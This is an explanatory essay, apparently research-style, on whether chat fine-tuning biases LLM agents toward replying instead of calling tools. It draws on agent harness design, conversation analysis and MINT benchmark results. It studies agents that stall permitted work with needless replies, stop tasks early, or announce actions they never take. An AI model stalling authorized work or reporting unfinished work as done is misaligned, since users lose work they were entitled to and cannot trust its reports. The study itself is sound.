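# Does chat fine-tuning bias autonomous agents toward replying over acting?

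## How an agent chooses between replying and acting

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can carry out actions, such as running commands, searching the web or editing files. The model produces only text, some of it for a person to read and some in a fixed structure that the software can execute. Developers build most agents from models first trained as conversational assistants, which are supposed to answer whatever someone sends them. But an agent partway through a job often should run another search or test instead of replying. Whether the earlier training still pulls agents toward replying depends partly on the training data and partly on the software, which determines what happens to the job when the model replies.

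### From predicting text to holding a conversation

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. It only continues the text it is given. After a question, it may write an answer or five more questions in the same style, because web pages contain both.

Chat fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant, usually in two stages, as described in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to recognize and respond to instructions. In preference training, people then compare outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the model directly on the comparisons.

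An influential early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts for the supervised stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Text generation made up 45.6% of the reward-model data, open question answering 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%, and most of the rest was chat, rewriting, summarizing and similar tasks. In every named category, the fitting response is a piece of writing. A bias toward replying is therefore plausible, because a model trained on these prompts had little occasion to learn that the fitting response is sometimes an action.

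Training recipes have changed since 2022. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of that recipe, lists 227,579 tool-use examples among the roughly 2.1 million (about 11%) that the model learns to imitate in its supervised stage. The same stage includes 302,406 examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The paper lists no tool-use examples for the preference training that follows. Dataset sizes alone cannot show whether preference training weakens the tool use learned earlier. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) calls the lack of advanced tool use in the institute's "Think" reasoning models a known limitation for building agents, and adds function-calling data to their training.

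The stages also overlap. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the supervised version of Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the supervised Think model and then trains on about 2.2 million examples, including function calls. Comparing the Olmo 3 base model with the finished Instruct model therefore varies conversation, reasoning and tool-use training together. Chat fine-tuning is no longer a single step that experimenters can add or remove, which complicates causal claims about its effects.

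### Chat templates and tool calls

A conversation reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used open-source model library, explains the conversion. A template labels each message with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. Control tokens mark the boundaries between messages, often including one for the end of a message. When it is the model's turn, the software usually appends a generation prompt, the tokens that open an assistant message. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

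The template opens a space for the assistant after every user message, and the model can fill it with either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is output in a fixed structure that names a tool and supplies its arguments. For example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a tool called shell that takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model writes the request, and the harness, the software around the model, executes it and returns the result.

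### The agent loop and its stopping rule

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex puts these pieces together. In slightly simplified form:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the tool descriptions, the standing instructions, a note on permissions, the current folder and the user's message.
2. The model generates output from that prompt.
3. If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and returns to step 2.
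4. If the output is a message for the user with no tool call, the harness displays it and hands control back.

In Bolin's running example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model calls the shell to print the file, the harness appends the contents, and the loop continues until the model writes that it has added the diagram. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions by the developer of one harness, gives the usual names for the parts of this loop. A turn is everything from the message that starts work to the moment the harness gives control back. In each step of a turn, the harness queries the model once and then runs whatever tools the output calls for. A single Codex turn could contain hundreds of tool calls but always ends with an assistant message, which Bolin notes may be either an answer or a question for the user.

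The stopping rule, fourth in the list, depends only on the form of the output. It doesn't check whether the diagram exists. Anthropic's interface works in much the same way, with different labels. Each response carries a stop reason. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, "tool_use" means that the model is calling a tool, and "end_turn" means that it completed its response naturally. The basic sample loop in that documentation continues on "tool_use" and returns anything else as the final response, so a reply cut off by a length limit ends the loop just as a finished one does.

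### When a reply is an error

Reply bias can now be written as a probability. Take a step at which the agent could make at least one tool call that the user has authorized and that would advance the task. The quantity of interest is

r = P(text-only reply | an authorized and useful tool call is available),

where a text-only reply is a model message that contains words and no tool call. The hypothesis is that chat fine-tuning raises r when the tools, the instructions and the harness stay the same. That is a claim about cause. It is separate from the claim that r is high enough to matter in practice, and separate again from the claim that r is still high in the models of late 2026.

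The condition in this definition is necessary because every successful Codex turn ends in a text-only reply, so a raw count of such endings is no evidence of bias. Sometimes the agent also has no authorized call to make. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents should pause in certain situations, such as when a user says "give Sarah a bonus" without specifying which Sarah or how much. The agent has no valid call there, so it is correct to ask. It is also correct to ask before a step that would create a binding commitment without the user's explicit approval. The paper also lists situations in which an agent cannot tell whether its last action worked, but these are less clear-cut. If the agent can easily check, for example by reading the record back, then a useful call is available and stopping to report the doubt is an error.

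OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, guidance for its current models, sets nearly the same boundary. It advises developers to have the model stop for a significant change in scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision that belongs to the user, or an irreversible or destructive action. Otherwise, the model should take any "authorized next step" itself. The guidance treats replying with a plan, a suggestion or a question about a routine decision as a needless handoff to the user.

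Whether tools are useful depends on the model as well as the task. *Olmo 3* reports scores on LitQA2, a set of questions about scientific papers, with and without tools for searching the literature. With the tools, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B rose from 24.4 to 38.2, while Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 36.0 to 29.8. The Qwen model did better on average when it answered from memory, so an evaluator would be wrong to mark every such answer as reply bias.

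### Five events that look alike in a log

A log often records little more than that a run ended in words. Several different events leave that trace.

| Event | What the log contains | Does it show reply bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | An account of the work, then the end of the turn | Only if required work remains and the agent could still do it |
| Clarifying question | A question to the user, then the end of the turn | Only if a useful, authorized call did not depend on the answer |
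| Announced but unperformed action | "I'll run the tests now", with no call | Yes, if the agent had the tool and permission to use it |
| Malformed tool call | Something like a call, which the harness could not execute | No, since the output was an attempt to act |
| Reply to a message that needed none | An acknowledgement of a notice or status update | Yes, if it displaced a useful call |

The most damaging confusion is between a final report and an early stop that looks like one. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents a run in which the model qwen3.7-max stopped work on a multi-stage research task after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had produced a hypothesis and a way to falsify it, but no experiment code. It then wrote that it was stopping and added "Ready for your next instruction." The run scored zero. The recorded stop reason was "end_turn", as it would have been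 for a completed project, so the failure can be detected only by comparing the message with the task.

When an agent announces an action, it is also necessary to check whether it had the means to carry it out. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with agents that promise things they have no way of doing. These agents had no useful tool call to make, so their mistake was the promise itself. Methods of sorting logs can also hide cases where an agent announces an action and doesn't take it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) classifies an agent's messages by position. Text before the last tool call counts as a plan if it contains phrases such as "let me", and the last response of a session counts as the self-report. This rule is reasonable for comparing plans with reports, but under it an unkept "let me run the tests" at the end of a session would count as a report.

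A malformed tool call may have nothing to do with the model's tendency to talk. Anthropic warns that a length limit can cut a call off in the middle, which is fixed by raising the limit. Harnesses also routinely generate messages that need no answer. Joshi says it is common to end a turn while a long command runs in the background and start a new one when a notice arrives that the command has finished, although nobody has asked anything.

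Existing classifications separate some of these events. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) has different codes for asking for clarification, communicating an outcome and refusing. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish premature termination from an incorrectly invoked tool. They have a third category for actions that do not match the preceding reasoning, including actions that are missing. Such labels are hard to apply automatically. When Bi and colleagues had language models attribute failures without further help, the best model, GPT-5.1 from late 2025, was right 18.15% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a model's count of early stops in the logs still needs to be checked by hand.

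### How a small tendency adds up

Suppose each step has the same independent probability p of a needless reply that ends the run. The probability of completing n steps without such a reply is then (1 − p)^n. For 100 steps, this is about 37% if p = 1% and about 90% if p = 0.1%. With p = 0.1%, it falls to about 61% over 500 steps. Runs of 100 steps are realistic, since Joshi sets the harness's step limit at about 100.

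A rate this low is hard to detect by testing isolated steps. At p = 0.1%, a test of 300 steps would most likely produce no needless replies, even though about one in ten 100-step runs would end in one. Estimating the rate from whole runs is more sensitive. If 20% of 100-step runs end in a needless reply, the rate per step is only about 0.22%.

The value of p is surely not exactly constant. The qwen3.7-max run stopped at the boundary between two stages of the work, where a summary comes naturally, and much of the risk plausibly lies at such boundaries. If so, the number of stages matters more than the number of steps. Five boundaries with a 10% risk each leave a 59% chance of finishing, however many calls lie between them. The formula also assumes that nobody is there to type "continue". If someone is, a needless reply causes only a short delay.

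### Rival explanations

Even a careful count of needless replies would not show that chat fine-tuning causes them. The simplest alternative explanation is that a weak model may write text when it cannot work out the next call. Joshi lists announcing work without making a call among the habits of weak models, along with empty replies, repeated calls and calls to tools that do not exist. If weakness is the cause, needless replies should become rarer as models improve, whatever conversations they were trained on, and should cluster at difficult steps alongside those other errors. A habit from chat should also appear at easy steps, where the same model can make the call.

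Output format can make an agent stop early even when the model has no habit of doing so. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models made from the same base model that use different control tokens, and warns that using the wrong tokens makes performance drastically worse. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, written for an earlier model, describes a label that marks each assistant message as either commentary or final answer. If a developer's software drops the label, a remark such as "I'll inspect the logs" can be mistaken for the final answer, and the run can stop early. If format is the cause, fixing it should change the rate of early stops immediately, without any change to the model's weights. Format can also distort comparisons between base and chat-tuned models. *Olmo 3* found that simple prompts greatly outperformed standard chat-style templates when reinforcement learning started from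 a base model whose training text had left out most special formatting. A base model that acts poorly inside a chat template may just be unfamiliar with the template.

Harness rules determine whether a needless reply becomes an early stop. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), sending a message never ends the episode, and the agent has to send a separate termination signal. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), while the agent is talking with a simulated user, the harness intercepts text without a tool call and asks the model to resend it through a messaging tool. If the harness causes the early stops, moving one model between harnesses with different rules should change the number of early stops much more than it changes r. The harness can also affect r through the text it adds to the history. Anthropic advises developers never to add text directly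 after a tool result, because Claude picks up the pattern of user input after every tool use and ends its turn to match. Removing the added text should then prevent these stops.

It is harder to tell whether an agent stops because its instructions are unclear or out of habit. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, but does not say how often. If ambiguity is the only cause, needless replies should nearly vanish once the instructions state the required outcome and the limits of the agent's authority. Developers write prompts that tell agents to keep going, but the success of such a prompt doesn't identify the cause, since an instruction can override a habit as well as resolve a doubt. If an agent still stops needlessly when its instructions are complete, that is stronger evidence of a habit.

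Developers may also train models to pause on purpose. OpenAI's suggested default policy for GPT-5.4 is to proceed without asking when the intent is clear and the next step is reversible and low-risk, and to ask before steps that are irreversible or have outside effects, such as sending, purchasing or deleting. A model trained toward such a policy should stop mostly before purchases and deletions, and hardly ever before searching or reading a file. There is no reason to expect the same pattern if the stops are a habit left over from conversation. Either kind of stopping would come from training, possibly from the same stage, so where a model stops is better evidence of the cause than the fact that it began stopping after fine-tuning.

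## What conversation analysis says a message obliges

If chat training gives a model a habit of replying, the habit presumably comes from the conversations in its training data, and people follow norms when they converse. Conversation analysis studies those norms, mostly by examining recordings of ordinary talk line by line. Its best-known early papers, published between 1968 and 1974, argue that some turns oblige the other person to respond. An agent that receives a request and silently runs the right command breaks this norm if the response has to be in words, but may satisfy it if any fitting response will do.

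### Summons, pairs and turns

In *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (1968), Schegloff studied the openings of roughly 500 telephone calls to and from the police. The person who picked up spoke first in every call but one. In the exception, the police made the call, the person who picked up was silent for a second, and the officer said "Hello" before the other person said "American Red Cross." Schegloff looked for a more general rule that would cover this call as well as the others. He proposed that a ringing phone is a summons, like calling someone's name, and that the person who picks up owes an answer. On this account, the officer's "Hello" was another summons, made because the first had gone unanswered.

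Schegloff calls the link between a summons and its answer conditional relevance. Suppose a cook calls "Maya?" across a kitchen. Maya's answer is now due. If she says "Yes?", both of them take it as an answer to the call. If she says nothing, her answer is "officially absent," unlike the other things she isn't saying, and the cook has grounds to call again. Once she answers, the cook has to say more, and she has to stay and listen.

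Maya can also answer by looking up. Schegloff counts turning the eyes or body toward the caller as possible answers to a summons, so the theory allowed for nonverbal responses from the start.

Schegloff and Sacks, in *Opening up Closings* (1973), described a wider class of such sequences, which they called adjacency pairs, such as a question and its answer, two greetings, or an offer and its acceptance or refusal. The two utterances come from different speakers, one directly after the other, and the type of the first limits what can complete the pair. The basic rule is that the speaker of a recognizable opening should then stop, and another speaker should produce a matching completion. If a guest asks "Is there any milk left?" and stops, the host should speak next, with an answer such as "Half a carton" rather than a greeting. If nobody speaks, the silence counts as the host not answering.

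People can't end a conversation just by going quiet, because others can take the silence as one person's failure to speak. Whoever stopped first would seem angry or brusque. Schegloff and Sacks argue that exchanging goodbyes helps solve this problem by removing the expectation that somebody will speak next. An agent's run doesn't need both sides to end it, and in the Codex loop it ends when the model sends a single text-only reply.

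Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), set out rules for who speaks next. The rules apply whenever the current turn reaches a point where it could be complete, in this order:

1. If the current speaker has selected someone, for example by asking that person a question, that person has the right and the obligation to speak.
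2. If not, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue, and the rules apply again at the next possible end point.

At a dinner for three, the question "Ben, did you lock the car?" obliges Ben to speak. After a remark like "The parking garage was full," Ben or the third guest may respond, the speaker may continue, or they may all keep eating, because the remark doesn't oblige anyone to reply.

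Chat templates remove most of the listener's freedom to let a remark pass, because they open an assistant turn after "The build server was slow today" just as they do after "Why was the build server slow today?" If an assistant message follows every user message in a set of training conversations, the set contains no example of a listener reasonably staying silent. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can stay silent anyway. Developers can also have separate software decide who speaks next.

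### How strongly a turn calls for a response

The turn-taking rules make speaking either obligatory or optional. Stivers and Rossano (2012), in *Mobilising response in interaction*, argue that the pressure to respond comes in degrees. In about fifty hours of video-recorded English and Italian conversation, they found that requests, offers and invitations reliably received a response. Assessments, or remarks that evaluate something, usually did too, but people could let them pass without trouble. In one recording, Lance is shaping hamburger patties and says "These smell good." Gio, sitting beside him, says nothing for 0.8 seconds and then asks which patties are for their housemate. Neither treats the missing response as a lapse.

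Stivers and Rossano identify four features that increase the pressure to respond: question wording, question intonation, a subject the listener knows more about than the speaker, and the speaker's gaze. In a preliminary look at 336 requests for information, 70% had question wording, 82% concerned something in the listener's area of knowledge, and speakers were looking at the listener in 61%. Every request had at least one of the four features. Speakers also add features when a turn with fewer of them gets no response. For example, Kim tells her husband Mark that she put raisins in the salad. When he doesn't react, she looks at him and asks "D'you like that?", and he says that he loves raisins.

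In *A Scalar View of Response Relevance*, a reply to two critics, Stivers and Rossano (2010) compare this pressure to a dimmer switch. Schegloff, one of the critics, had suggested that there might instead be two classes of action, with requests and similar actions obliging a response outright and a graded model applying only to actions such as assessments. Stivers and Rossano answer that the same features make a response more likely in both cases, so separate classes are unnecessary. Their evidence on assessments consists of closely analyzed extracts rather than response rates. It is good evidence that the design of a turn matters, but weaker evidence for a single continuous scale. On either view, a request calls for a response much more strongly than a passing remark does.

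Text chat has no gaze or intonation, although a question mark partly replaces intonation. Stivers and Rossano also suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people respond aloud more often when they can't see each other, because a speaker who hears nothing may have lost the listener. If they are right, a short acknowledgment makes sense in text chat, where the user may have no other sign that anyone has read the message. An agent has less reason to send one if its commands appear on the user's screen as it works. Even where an acknowledgment is useful, the agent can send it along with a tool call.

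### Requests that a deed can answer

The 1973 and 1974 papers describe the obligation as an obligation to speak. An adjacency pair consists of two utterances, and whoever the speaker selects has to talk. Both papers relied on audio recordings, though, and a tape of a meal captures someone asking for the salt but not anyone passing it. The turn-taking paper also aimed only to explain how people share out turns at talk, which doesn't require deciding whether passing the salt answers the request.

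Researchers working from video have found that an action often serves as the response. Rauniomaa and Keisanen (2012), in *Two multimodal formats for responding to requests*, studied requests for objects and services in 16 hours of casual English conversation. People who granted a request either did what the other person wanted, such as handing over a sweet, or accepted aloud and then did it. Linguistics Research Digest (2012), a blog that summarizes linguistics papers, gives an example from the same study in which the action comes much later: "Okay, I'll do it next time I'm in town."

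A response can also begin as a physical movement before it is complete. Kent's *Compliance, resistance and incipient compliance when responding to directives* describes how children respond when their parents tell them to do something. Kent uses "incipient compliance" to mean a preparatory movement that signals that the child may be about to comply.

Later work groups such cases under the term recruitment. Rossi, Floyd and Enfield, in *Recruitments and pragmatic typology* (2020), use it for sequences in which one person's behavior, whether or not it is a request, solicits or occasions another's help. Kendrick, in *Recruitment in English* (2020), draws on earlier work with Drew to separate requests, which oblige the other person to help, from visible signs of trouble, which only create an opportunity to help. In one of Kendrick's recordings, a student leans across a table and tilts his head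 to see a picture in a book that is upside down to him. The woman holding the book lifts it up for him without being asked. An agent is in a similar position when a tool result contains an error message. Nobody has asked it anything, but the helpful response is usually to look into the error.

Kendrick identified 211 recruitment sequences in nearly twelve hours of video from the United States and Britain. The table gives the form of the responses, next to a rough equivalent for an agent. The agent equivalents are not part of Kendrick's study.

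| Form of the response | Share in Kendrick's data | Nearest equivalent for an agent | Effect in the Codex loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 35.0% (69) | A tool call with no text for the user | The run continues |
| Words and action | 37.6% (74) | Text and a tool call in the same output | The run continues |
| Words only | 18.8% (37) | A text-only reply | The run ends |

Of the 143 responses that included a relevant action, 48% had no words. The responses in words alone were not all failures to help, since they could include requests for clarification and postponements as well as refusals. In one postponement, a man asks a friend to hold on while he finishes peeling a carrot.

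The analogy fails when the action comes after the words. A person who says "Sure" and then gets up has granted the request normally. But if an agent writes "Sure, I'll run the tests" in one output and leaves the tool call for the next, the Codex loop ends the run before the tool call. Some early stops could therefore come from agents that correctly follow the human order but run in a harness that stops them before they act. Postponement has the same problem, since an agent that promises to do something later needs the user or the harness to restart it.

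English speakers are also unusually likely to speak when they comply. Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, analyzed 1,100 recruitment events in eight languages, including Polish and Murrinhpatha, a language of northern Australia. Among the events with one of three clear outcomes, people complied in 752, refused in 90 and ignored the other person in 108. In most of the languages, most people who complied did so without words. But people used words in 73 of the 75 refusals whose form the researchers could determine, and gave a reason in 67 of all 90. An agent that declines a request should likewise say so and explain why, so a text-only reply is appropriate in that case.

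English and Italian speakers had about 2.5 and 1.9 times the average odds of using words when responding, and the difference came from the responses in which they complied. Rossi and colleagues see no single explanation, but point out that speakers of these languages often phrase requests as questions. "Bring me a knife" calls only for the knife, while "Can you bring me a knife?" also makes it relevant to say "Yes" before fetching it. If models have picked up this pattern, an agent should be more likely to reply in words to "Can you run the tests?" than to "Run the tests."

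These recordings show small favors among family, friends and neighbors, and the researchers left out encounters at work and in shops. Someone who asks for a knife can see it arrive, but someone who gives an agent a three-hour job may be elsewhere, and has good reason to want the agent to accept the job at the start and report back at the end. The findings on wordless compliance therefore apply more directly to single steps within a job than to the job as a whole.

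### Obligations in a dialogue system

Decades before language-model agents, programmers had to decide explicitly how a machine should weigh an obligation to respond against its own plans. *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* (Traum and Allen, 1994) describes one solution, used in TRAINS, a research system that helped a user plan rail shipments. Earlier systems were mostly built on the idea that people answer because of shared goals, with the listener working out what the speaker wants and deciding to help. But people also answer strangers whose goals they don't share, and someone who can't or won't answer a question will usually say so. Traum and Allen therefore represented obligations separately from goals.

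The system dealt with its obligations first. If it had none, it did what it already intended to do, and if it had no such intentions, it considered its wider goals. A question obliged it to answer, and a request obliged it to accept or reject the request. If it accepted, it was then also obliged to do what the user had asked.

This order builds in a preference for replying. A user who kept asking questions could keep such a system from ever pursuing its own goals. Agreeing to a request did not discharge it, though, because the system still had to do what it had agreed to do. The basic Codex loop has no comparable check for promises that the agent has yet to keep. A language model can often work out from the conversation what it has promised, but only if the harness queries it again. Programmers could also inspect and change the ranking in TRAINS, but if a language model ranks replying above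 acting, researchers have to infer that from its behavior or from measurements of its internal workings.

### What a model could learn from transcripts

In another of Kendrick's recordings, Vivian asks Shane to move over a little on the couch and adds "can you?" He starts moving before she has finished, says "yep" once he has moved, and she thanks him. A transcript of the words alone would contain the request, the "yep" and the thanks. A model trained on many transcripts like this could learn that the "yep" earned the thanks. If someone complied silently, the transcript would show no response. Refusals would still appear, because people nearly always put them into words.

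This suggests a possible source of reply bias. People may respond to a request with words, a deed or both, but written conversation preserves the words much better than the deeds. A model trained on it might therefore learn only the verbal part of the norm. The early conversation analysts are a partial precedent, since they worked from audio and described the obligation as one to speak. None of the studies of human conversation described here tested this conjecture on a language model, and there are problems with applying it to models' actual training data.

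One problem is that much written text does record actions. Base models are trained on novels and stage directions that describe people passing the salt, and on logs of computer sessions that contain commands and their results. If transcripts of human talk still caused the bias, base models should show it before any chat fine-tuning.

Chat data raise a different problem. An assistant without tools can only write, so the transcript includes everything it did. When a user asked InstructGPT for a story, the story was both the reply and the requested action. From such examples, a model could learn either to do what the user asks or to write something that fits the message. Both produce the same output until a request requires a tool, so these conversations can't show which one the model has learned. Examples of tool use can distinguish the two, and recent training recipes include many. The conjecture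 is therefore more plausible for the chat models of 2022 than for those of 2026.

Human norms also cannot establish the conjecture by themselves. A model that had absorbed the whole norm would often respond to a request by acting without comment, as people do. Getting from the human norm to reply bias requires a further claim about what the training data leave out, and that claim needs its own evidence. Training also enforces replying differently from human conversation. Conversation analysts infer that a response was obligatory when its absence leads people to ask again or complain, or leads the silent person to offer an excuse. Training on examples and preference ratings could produce constant replying in a model that has learned nothing about obligation, only that the assistant's text comes after the marker that ends a user's message.

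*Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak* (Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter, 2024) used concepts from conversation analysis to test whether language models could predict the points within an unscripted spoken turn at which a listener could speak. Human participants had marked these points, and the models of the time predicted them poorly. We would expect this if models learn less about the parts of conversation that writing records badly, such as timing. But the study supports the conjecture only indirectly, because it tested the timing of speech and gave the models no choice between talking and acting.

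A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same conversations, with the assistant's actions shown as tool calls. For one copy, the experimenters would delete the calls and keep the text. Both copies would then need the same brief training in the tool-call format, so that neither failed because it didn't know how to make a call. The conjecture predicts a higher r, the probability of a needless reply, in the copy trained on conversations without the calls. If r were equal in both, the missing actions would be an unlikely cause of needless replies.

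A cheaper experiment would vary only the wording of requests to existing models. Experimenters could compare "Can you run the tests?" with "Run the tests" in settings where it is clear that the user wants the tests run and the agent has the tool. A higher r for the question would match the pattern that Rossi and colleagues describe in English. To connect that difference to chat fine-tuning, the experimenters would also have to show that it is smaller or absent in the base model.

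The same method could show whether a model has learned a norm or has just learned to reply at a certain position in the template. Stivers and Rossano's account implies that a question should draw more replies than an assessment of the same thing. If r rises and falls with how strongly a message calls for a response, the model has learned something like the verbal half of the human norm. If r is equally high after a question, a passing remark and an automated notice when each arrives as a user message, but drops when the same sentence arrives as a tool result, the simpler explanation is that the model replies where the template has usually contained a reply.

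## Base models compared with their chat-tuned versions

A simple way to look for an effect of chat fine-tuning is to give a base model and a chat model made from it the same tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this for nine pairs in MINT, a benchmark they published at ICLR in 2024. They found that tuning generally made models worse at tasks that take several turns. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so MINT may help identify a cause but can't show how agents behave in 2026.

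### How MINT works

MINT has 586 tasks taken from eight older datasets. There are 316 reasoning problems, 136 programming problems and 134 household tasks. The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of a home. A typical one is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. The model acts by writing Python code that calls tools for actions such as moving around, opening cupboards and picking things up.

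In each turn, the model may first write out its reasoning, then must give either code in an "execute" tag, which the harness runs, or an answer in a "solution" tag. For a household task, the answer is just a word such as "done". The main test allows five turns and two proposed solutions. If the first proposal is wrong, a simulated user replies "Your answer is wrong" and the run continues.

If a turn contains neither tag, the harness returns an error message explaining the two options. A text-only reply therefore uses up one of the five turns but doesn't end the run, whereas in the Codex loop it would.

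### Losses on household tasks, gains on reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, including Meta's LLaMA-2 in three sizes. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each base model and its tuned version solved within five turns. Vicuna is a chat model that another team made from the LLaMA-2 base models. CodeLLaMA and Lemur are LLaMA-2 models with extra pretraining on code.

| Base model and tuned version | Household | Reasoning | Programming | All tasks |
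|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, Chat | 35.8 → 0.0 | 2.9 → 13.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 9.7 → 7.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, Chat | 50.0 → 3.7 | 3.5 → 19.6 | 5.2 → 2.2 | 14.5 → 11.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, Chat | 59.0 → 21.6 | 18.7 → 20.2 | 12.5 → 8.8 | 26.4 → 17.9 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Vicuna | 35.8 → 29.1 | 2.9 → 10.1 | 0.0 → 2.2 | 9.7 → 12.6 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, Vicuna | 50.0 → 8.2 | 3.5 → 11.1 | 5.2 → 2.2 | 14.5 → 8.4 |
| CodeLLaMA 7B, Instruct | 18.7 → 17.2 | 0.0 → 7.9 | 0.0 → 2.2 | 4.3 → 8.7 |
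| CodeLLaMA 13B, Instruct | 56.0 → 50.0 | 8.5 → 4.8 | 4.4 → 2.2 | 18.4 → 14.5 |
| CodeLLaMA 34B, Instruct | 63.4 → 37.3 | 17.4 → 14.9 | 18.4 → 2.2 | 28.2 → 17.1 |
| Lemur 70B, Chat | 61.2 → 59.7 | 16.1 → 31.6 | 15.4 → 27.2 | 26.3 → 37.0 |

For LLaMA-2 70B, the household tasks account for the whole drop. The chat version solved 50 fewer household tasks than the base version (29 instead of 79), five more reasoning problems and five fewer programming problems. At 13B, the chat version solved 62 fewer household tasks and 51 more reasoning problems.

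Reply bias could produce this pattern. Household tasks require actions, while a mathematics question can be answered in words, so a model that tended to answer everything in words would gain on reasoning and lose on household tasks. The results by number of turns are also consistent with reply bias. With a single turn, in which a model can only answer, the LLaMA-2 chat versions beat their base models at every size. With three or more turns, they did worse than their base models at every size.

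### Were the chat models talking instead of acting?

An appendix to the paper reports how many turns had neither tag, a count that would include any text-only replies. On household tasks, LLaMA-2 7B Chat averaged 1.13 turns with neither tag out of 4.40, or about 26%, while its base model produced none. That difference is consistent with reply bias.

The 13B model is a strong counterexample. Its chat version averaged 0.00 turns without a tag over 134 tasks, which means it had none in roughly 600 turns. It still solved only 5 household tasks, compared with 67 for the base model. Text-only replies can't explain any of that loss. They also can't easily explain all of the loss at 7B, where the chat version solved nothing despite producing about 3.3 tagged turns per task, nearly as many as the base model's 3.5. The appendix has no figures for the 70B chat model.

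A model could also fail by declaring a task done too soon. This wouldn't appear as an error in the appendix, since "done" inside a solution tag is valid output. But a failed run can end before the fifth turn only if the model uses up both of its proposals. The 13B chat model's household runs averaged 4.54 turns, so few of them can have stopped much before the limit.

Claude 2, a chat model from Anthropic, is a better candidate for early stopping. It solved 14.2% of the household tasks and its runs averaged 3.51 turns, so its failed runs must have ended at least one turn early on average, often because it had used up both proposals. But Wang and colleagues had no base version of Claude 2 for comparison, so the early stopping can't be attributed to chat fine-tuning.

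The programming problems provide some evidence that chat models answer too early. LLaMA-2 13B averaged 4.96 turns on these problems as a base model and 3.02 as a chat model, although both versions failed nearly all of them. The chat version therefore submitted both of its solutions by about the third turn, when it could still have run its code against the provided tests. This comes close to reply bias, since a useful tool call was available. However, answering early lost the chat version at most four problems, and some of the base model's extra turns may have been wasted.

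Something else must explain most of the household losses, possibly the worked example in every prompt. Wang and colleagues supplied a separate example for each type of household task, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, while all the reasoning problems shared one example. Base models are good at continuing a pattern, so they may have solved many household tasks by copying the example and changing the object names. That would help explain how LLaMA-2 7B, which solved 2.9% of the reasoning problems, could do more than twice as well as Claude 2 on household tasks. If tuning made models worse at copying examples, their household scores would fall even if they had no tendency to talk instead of act.

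The chat models may also have done less in each turn. The code in one worked example searches up to 19 places for a lettuce in a single loop. A model that looked in one cupboard and waited for the result would run out of turns before finding it. Waiting after each small step could be a habit from conversation, but it wouldn't raise r, the probability of a needless reply, because every turn would contain a tool call. Wang and colleagues released the models' outputs, so researchers could test this explanation by counting the calls in each turn.

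### Formatting errors and training-data artifacts

Tuning usually made models better at using the required tags. The appendix covers both versions in eight of the nine pairs. In six of those, the share of turns with neither tag fell after tuning, though only barely for Lemur. The largest change was in CodeLLaMA 7B, from 58% to 7%. Anyone relying on overall scores to compare the versions could mistake this improvement in format for an improvement in acting.

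The share rose in LLaMA-2 7B Chat and CodeLLaMA 34B Instruct. In CodeLLaMA, the cause was a formatting habit. In every programming task, and in none of the others, the model wrapped its code in a `[PYTHON]` label instead of the execute tag it was instructed to use. Meta had used the same label when generating programming examples for the model's training. In a sample run, the model writes a function inside the wrong label, receives the error message, repeats the mistake, and uses the right tag on its third attempt. The first two attempts were malformed tool calls, not replies. This habit probably explains much of the fall in the model's programming score from 18.4% to 2.2%. It can't explain the fall in household tasks from 63.4% to 37.3%, where the label never appeared and only about 1% of turns had neither tag.

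Vicuna had a different problem, in that it learned to put a backslash before each underscore, which makes Python code fail. Its developers trained it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and Wang and colleagues found the same error in 15% of the ShareGPT examples they examined. In one run, a simulated expert tells the model that the backslashes are the problem. The model apologizes three times, each time writing that it should remove them and then repeating the error.

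This artifact matters especially for household tasks because the tools for picking up an object and opening a cupboard have underscores in their names. *A new benchmark tailored for LLMs' multi-turn interactions* (2023), a summary by Xingyao Wang, the MINT paper's first author, describes the problem as more severe in Vicuna 13B than in Vicuna 7B. The backslashes could account for much of the drop in Vicuna 13B's household score from 50.0% to 8.2%.

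### Which part of the tuning caused the losses?

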